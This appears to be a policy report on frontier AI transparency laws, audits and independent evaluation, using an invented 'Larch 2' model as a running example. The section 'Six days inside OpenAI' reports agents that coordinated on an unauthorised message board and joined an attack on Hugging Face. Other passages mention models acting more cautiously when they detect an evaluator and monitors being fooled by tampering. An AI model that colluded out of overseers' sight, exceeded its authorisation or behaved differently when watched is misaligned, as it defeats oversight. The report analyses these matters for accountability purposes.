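California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological,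 radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or other serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds and assesses models against them. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains this information meets the reporting requirement.

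A developer with less revenue has to state only basic facts about its model, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It could release a model as powerful as a large developer's without publishing any test results.

A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report about a model it uses only internally, so Anthropic didn't need to publish one on its unreleased Model 2. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

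Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. They must keep the unredacted information for five years, but this duty covers only what they wrote in the document and then removed. If a developer never included a confidence interval, the rule doesn't require it to keep the data behind one.

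Frontier developers of any size may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The wording covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so a developer could break the law by inventing a danger to make its model look impressive. But only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

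The California State Assembly, in its analysis of SB 53, called this a "very light-touch approach" and described it as much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed. A previous version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

### New York's extra powers and Illinois's audits

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's definitions, its four summaries, its redaction rules and its ban on misleading statements.

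New York's law requires the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail", a phrase California's law lacks. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The most important difference for test documentation is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office might therefore be able to require baselines and error ranges without a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers.

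Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from developers' own documentation to independent verification. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency reports.

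The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also describe the audit's method and the information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

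DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the law exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to get one sometimes.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to publish a framework and the audits both start in 2028. DLA Piper gives January 2027 as the start of the law and lists only the audits as delayed. The Act also requires developers to provide summaries of their assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This will make it easier to collect scores from many reports, but it won't help anyone verify a score if the summary omits the test conditions.

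### Promises made in Seoul and at the White House

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to assess severe risks from their most advanced models, set thresholds for intolerable risks and publish a safety framework. They promised to be transparent about how they implement these commitments, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They also agreed to share more detail with trusted actors, such as their home governments. The commitments don't set a required format for reporting test results or a penalty for breaking them.

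President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the controls.

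The board committee receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish those reports or send them to the government. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies promise to meet and establish standards, and they accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord could matter more than its text suggests if they agree on standards for reporting tests.

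### The rules compared

| Regime | Who is covered | What they write about tests | Who receives it | What they can redact | How long they keep records | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Providers of models with systemic risk; the Code covers only signatories | Results, methods, elicitation and, where applicable, human baselines | AI Office; the public may get a summary | From the official report, only what national security law requires | At least 10 years under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
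| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; only those with revenue above $500 million must cover tests | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Public; state emergency office for internal use | Trade secrets, security and safety details, and whatever another law protects | 5 years for redacted information | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in California, with a detailed framework | Public; financial services department for internal use | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
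| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, in machine-readable form, plus annual audits from 2028 | Public; emergency agency and, for audits, also the attorney general | As in California | As in California; audit reports for as long as a model is deployed, plus 5 years | As in New York |
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | How they assess risks and set thresholds | Public; trusted actors get more detail | Hazardous or commercially sensitive information | No rule | None |
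| White House accord | Six companies | Reports on whether controls work | Board committee | No rule | No rule | None |

For a large company, the maximum penalty is much higher in the EU than in New York or Illinois. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU. In New York or Illinois, it could be fined at most $3 million (0.015% of its revenue) for a repeat violation, although a state could seek penalties for several violations at once.

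### A lawful report that nobody can check

Suppose the developer of Larch 2 is a large frontier developer and its invented baking test measures a dangerous ability. It includes this statement in its transparency report:

> Under our framework, we assessed whether Larch 2 poses a catastrophic risk. It scored 71% on our internal test, below our threshold of 75%, and we judge the risk to be low. No outside evaluators took part. Our safety committee reviewed the results before release, as our framework requires.

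The statement seems to contain all four summaries that the three states require. But a reader can't tell how experts would do on the test, how much the score might change with other questions, or whether the model could search the web. The state laws require developers to publish a document covering certain main topics, but let them decide what detail to give about each test. Under the California and Illinois laws, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practices, so a developer could ignore STREAM and NIST AI 800-2.

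The ban on misleading statements might still apply to this example. The earlier 95% confidence interval for Larch 2 ran from 64% to 78%, so the true score could plausibly be above the threshold of 75%. If the developer knew this, a prosecutor could argue that "below our threshold" was misleading without the interval. The developer could reply that it had in good faith compared the score with the threshold exactly as its framework described. The prosecutor would have a stronger case if the developer had also run the test with better tools, got a score of 80% and left that result out.

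An Illinois auditor would probably not treat missing baselines or error ranges as a deviation if the developer's framework never promised them. The auditor could read the unredacted report, but the missing facts might not be there either. The audit could still reveal a statement that contradicts the developer's own records, because the ban on misleading statements is in the same section of the law as the duties the auditor checks. How well auditors can detect such contradictions depends on their methods and independence.

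In the EU, the same four sentences would fall far short of a Model Report. The Code requires the report to explain the scoring and elicitation, provide sample answers and, where applicable, compare the results with human scores. But the developer could use much the same sentences in its public summary. European officials could use the report to check the claim that the score supports, while researchers and journalists would know no more than readers in California.

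A company that signed only the Seoul commitments could publish the same statement and argue that it had been transparent about its assessment. The White House accord wouldn't require a company to publish even that statement.

### How a vague law can create a precise duty

Large developers in all three states must comply with their own frameworks and can face a penalty if they don't. If the developer of Larch 2 wrote in its framework that it would publish a confidence interval with every score, leaving one out would be a violation. This is the most direct way to make a reporting standard binding under the current state laws.

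The law also gives companies a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a company can't break a promise to report error ranges if it never made one. A company can also remove an existing promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It is therefore useful to compare successive versions of a framework, since a change in what the company promises to report may matter more than a new test score.

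California's law also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. A tester who knew that the developer had run a test five times and published only the lowest score could report this. According to DLA Piper, Illinois adopted these protections but New York's RAISE Act did not.

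### Trend claims and incident counts

Most of these duties cover one model at one point in time, so they do little to improve trend claims. The Code is a partial exception because it requires a Model Report to compare scores across versions of a model. Signatories also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached, and justify the estimate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists forecasting methods among the contents of a company's safety framework. A security firm that claims AI drives most ransomware has no duty under any of these laws or agreements.

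The state laws will also produce new numbers that writers could easily misuse. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California will publish anonymised, combined information about these incidents every year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. An incident that falls under all three laws could appear in all three annual reports, and readers would have no names to help them remove the duplicates. For example, a total compiled from the reports could rise from 10 in 2027 to 30 in 2029 without any increase in incidents.

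The definition of an incident is narrow too. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone steals or alters a model or its developer loses control of it. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in an ordinary test has no incident to report, so models could become much more dangerous in a year with no incidents.

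### Flexible rules or prescribed contents

Developers have a good argument for flexibility because testing methods change faster than laws. If a law had required every developer to report the single-answer virology test, on which o1 and o3 scored the same, the results would have been comparable but nearly useless. Prescribing what reports must contain could also force companies to publish hazardous questions, or encourage them to fill in forms instead of thinking about the risk.

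California's legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That is a weaker reason not to prescribe what developers with revenue above $500 million must document, because they already run the tests and usually have the missing numbers.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and finds that the law aligns with them only partially or vaguely. It calls the law "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure adequately addresses catastrophic risk.

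Some of the best evidence for the critics is in SB 53's own findings, where the legislature states that not all developers report enough, or consistently enough, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary. The law made reporting mandatory but did little to standardise what developers write about their tests, so two companies can both comply while describing their results too differently to compare.

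The critics have the better case on a few basic facts that apply to any test: which version of the model was tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how uncertain the score is. A law could require developers to report these facts, describe how they elicited the model's capabilities, and provide a baseline or explain why they have none, while letting them choose their own tests. New York could try this through its rule-making powers, and the six companies in the White House accord could adopt the same list at their next meeting.

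## Independent checking of evaluation claims

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether large developers keep the promises in their frameworks. A developer could pass such an audit despite reporting a wrong test score, because checking those promises does not require checking the score. Outsiders do at least four kinds of checking, and "independent evaluation" can refer to any of them. The table below applies them to Larch 2, the invented baking model that scored 71% and that its developer rated as low risk.

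| Activity | Question | What the outsider needs | What the outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a test | Does Larch 2 really score 71%? | The same model version, questions, prompts, settings and grading rules | Whether the score holds up, but not whether it matters |
| Reviewing evidence | Does a score of 71% support a rating of low risk? | The test design, results, threat model and written reasoning | Whether the conclusion follows, if the developer ran the test as described |
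| Auditing compliance | Did the safety committee review the results before release, as the framework requires? | The framework, decision records, logs and interviews with staff | Whether the developer followed its rules, but not whether the rules are good enough |
| Investigating an open question | Why did Larch 2 search the web for the answer key? | Raw transcripts, staff who can explain them, and freedom to request more data and run new experiments | The most likely explanation and how uncertain it is |

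### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members of the Forum, an industry body, use outside evaluators. Repeating every test takes a lot of resources, so evaluators usually repeat only those whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They may need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and grading rules, which the Forum acknowledges are often hard to get. Repeating a test can reveal a mistake in the original or a score that depends on small changes in wording.

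A reviewer who reads only documents can notice that a test of bioweapons skills mostly covers general microbiology, or that a developer has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But documents describe how a test or safeguard is supposed to work, so the reviewer won't see mistakes made in running it.

The Forum also describes outsiders who apply their own methods or attack a model's safeguards. Their results may depend less on who the model identifies as the user. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the research lab Transluce found models tended to answer more cautiously when they identified the user as an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have identified the user, so a developer may not notice the difference.

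The Forum uses the term "supplementation" for outside experts helping a developer design or run its internal tests. It acknowledges that this work focuses less on evaluating the developer's claims. Outside biologists thanked in a model report may therefore have helped with the developer's own tests rather than independently checked its claims.

### The four levels of frontier AI auditing

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims, using extensive access to non-public information. They want audits to consider the whole company, because an auditor can correctly assess a well-protected public model and still miss a riskier one used internally. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

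AAL-1, or limited assurance, covers one AI system and usually takes a few weeks. Auditors can query several versions of the model, switch its filters on and off, and run private tests. They can find dangerous capabilities that appear under standard methods, but they accept most of the company's statements without checking them. For example, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the minimum for all frontier AI and describe it as the peak of current practice.

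AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves. They see samples of the training and testing logs, read records of decisions, interview staff in several departments and rerun some of the company's tests. They also check that the audited model is the one the company has deployed. If the developer of Larch 2 had run its test five times and published only the lowest score, an AAL-2 auditor could find the other four in the logs. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-2 a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

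The main weakness of AAL-2 is that auditors examine only a sample. Suppose a company misreports two of its 50 internal tests, and an auditor reruns ten chosen at random. The auditor will miss both errors 64% of the time. The auditor would have to rerun 34 tests to have a 90% chance of finding at least one error.

An AAL-3, or high assurance, audit lasts for years. Auditors can examine any system or decision, including the models' internal workings, and they monitor major training runs as they happen. Certificates lapse when something important changes. Auditors at this level should detect most concealment, but a company might still fool them by tampering with the monitoring systems. Someone other than the company pays for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports.

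AAL-4, or very high assurance, is designed to work even if a company with large resources tries to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, test computer chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could cost several million dollars a year. Neither was feasible in January 2026, but they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon.

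The Forum's report is much less demanding. It leaves out auditing and compliance, and describes developers as deciding when to bring in evaluators and how deeply they should look. It also recommends giving evaluators "only the minimum information necessary", while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see records of computing use, incident reports and meeting notes. The minimum-information rule protects secrets, but it also lets the company decide what is necessary. For example, an auditor who sees only the records of Larch 2's published run has no way to discover the other four runs.

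Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The Forum represents the companies under examination, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain work if audits were required. Even so, the argument for wider access is stronger when the question is whether a company left something out.

### Claims too vague to verify

Auditors can verify a claim only if it is precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to pass them.

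Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. She considers verification valuable but thinks it is more urgent for companies and outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. She expects publication to let companies copy each other's safety methods, which they struggle to share privately for legal and social reasons. She also expects it to let scientists who don't profit from faster development help set standards, and to show readers which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

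Her argument is persuasive for statements such as "we judge the risk to be low". It applies less well to a score on a fixed test, which an outsider with the right model and records can reproduce. Audits might also push companies to make more precise claims, since an auditor can refuse to endorse a claim that nobody could test. But an audit that only checks compliance with a vague framework would help little.

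### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Cotra and two other researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is a good example of how to document a check on an open question.

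The report discloses the terms of the work, the dates of each visit, how OpenAI selected the data, and how the researchers discovered that the data were incomplete. By the end of the first visit, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They later took a random sample of 100 messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much broader set, and METR estimates that the final data include a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. These details let readers judge how much the investigators might have missed.

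OpenAI allowed METR to quote only 30 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and information about how it had trained and used the main model.

METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and its methodology appendix describes some of the agents' errors. But Cotra acknowledges that METR did not publish its code or the prompts it gave the agents. This matters because the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model gave misleading analyses. With the prompts, outsiders could at least look for instructions that might have biased the results.

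Cotra writes that a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can. That may be true of the published evidence, but she could also read the transcripts and help choose the excerpts.

The investigation's agreed scope also excluded whether training had led the agents to cooperate, a question that METR considers central. One OpenAI researcher suggested that they may have cooperated because OpenAI had trained them to do so in certain cases. Weeks earlier, METR had called for independent investigations into the "motives" behind serious misbehaviour and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

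### Who pays, chooses, edits and sets the deadline

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 of free access to the company's models. That is roughly the estimated price of an entire AAL-1 audit, so an evaluator without free access would have struggled to do the same work. Even an unpaid evaluator can have a reason to please the company it evaluates. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its decisions about wording and redactions.

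When a company pays its auditor, the fee shouldn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues argue that this rule isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees can count as a threat to the auditor's independence. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the White House accord, all paying the same amount, would get about 17% of its fees from each.

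Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that AI developers pay into a shared fund and that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members. A shared fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, but they would still depend on the industry if developers jointly controlled it.

Companies usually choose their own evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators. Accenture already had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and NPR found no mention of this potential conflict of interest in the two companies' press releases.

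Auditors benefit from working inside a company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warned that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their friends. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

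A company's right to edit evaluators' findings can undo the other protections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that embedded evaluators may publish their findings, but the company may remove material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. He ruled out removing a finding just because it is unfavourable. That limit is useful, but "proprietary" is broad, and Anthropic applied it to the most important evidence in METR's November report.

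Outside evaluators also often have little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release, but SecureBio got only four and had to reduce the scope of its work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI and would have missed most of the relevant activity if it had stopped then.

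### What evaluators should disclose about themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It includes questions about test conditions and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. According to the standard, an evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published an explanation of how it applies the standard. For example, developers may point out confidential business information in SecureBio's draft reports, but they have no authority to hide poor results.

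The items in this table draw on AEF-1 and on evaluators' own practice.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Money and free services | SecureBio accepts funding to cover its costs on some projects and states in every public report whether it did. |
| Business and personal ties | NPR reports that METR disclosed close personal relationships between some of its staff and AI company employees. |
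| Who set the scope and who chose the methods | OpenAI set the period that METR could investigate, and METR lists what was out of scope. |
| Access to the model and the dates | SecureBio had two early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filters for biological content off. |
| Who could edit the report, and whether the edits matter | METR states on its first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report says so. |
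| What the evaluator couldn't check | SecureBio did not systematically test whether users could get around GPT-5.5's safeguards. |

An evaluator should also report the share of its income that comes from the developer, since a small fee can matter a lot to a small organisation. These disclosures let readers take a conflict of interest into account, but don't remove it.

### Confidential access as the price of seeing anything

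Under METR's agreement, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, objected that OpenAI had imposed extremely restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes. They suggested the law may have to require this after serious incidents.

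The reply is that METR had no such powers, and that if it had refused the terms, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. Cooperating also improved the evidence, because OpenAI supplied more than a thousand transcripts and let nine researchers answer questions.

This reply holds as long as evaluators can publish the terms and state whether anything important is missing. Readers can then decide how much to trust the result, as they can with an attestation. If a company forbids even that, the evaluator should turn down the work, because its name would make the company's claims look better supported than they are. Evaluators could also ask permission to give the full version to a government institute. METR gave its private report to OpenAI, the company it was investigating.

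However, accepting weak terms can make them normal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that only legal requirements would change this. Until such requirements exist, evaluators would be in a stronger position if they agreed on which terms to refuse. AEF-1 could become such an agreement if enough evaluators refused to work below its minimum conditions.

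### Do companies act on the findings?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, looks for public evidence that companies respond to outside evaluations. Its researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings and used developers' own safety frameworks to classify 211 as evidence of a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer.

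Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They counted a response only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

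The 86% figure may overstate how many warnings companies ignored, because a company that fixed a problem without announcing it, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the share without any response would be 43%. The result also depends on the researchers' judgment of which risks were significant and which responses were proportionate.

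The study is still strong evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether a warning had any effect. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transport. A company could start by publishing a dated reply to every significant finding, stating what it changed or why it changed nothing. The evaluator could then repeat the test and report whether the fix worked.
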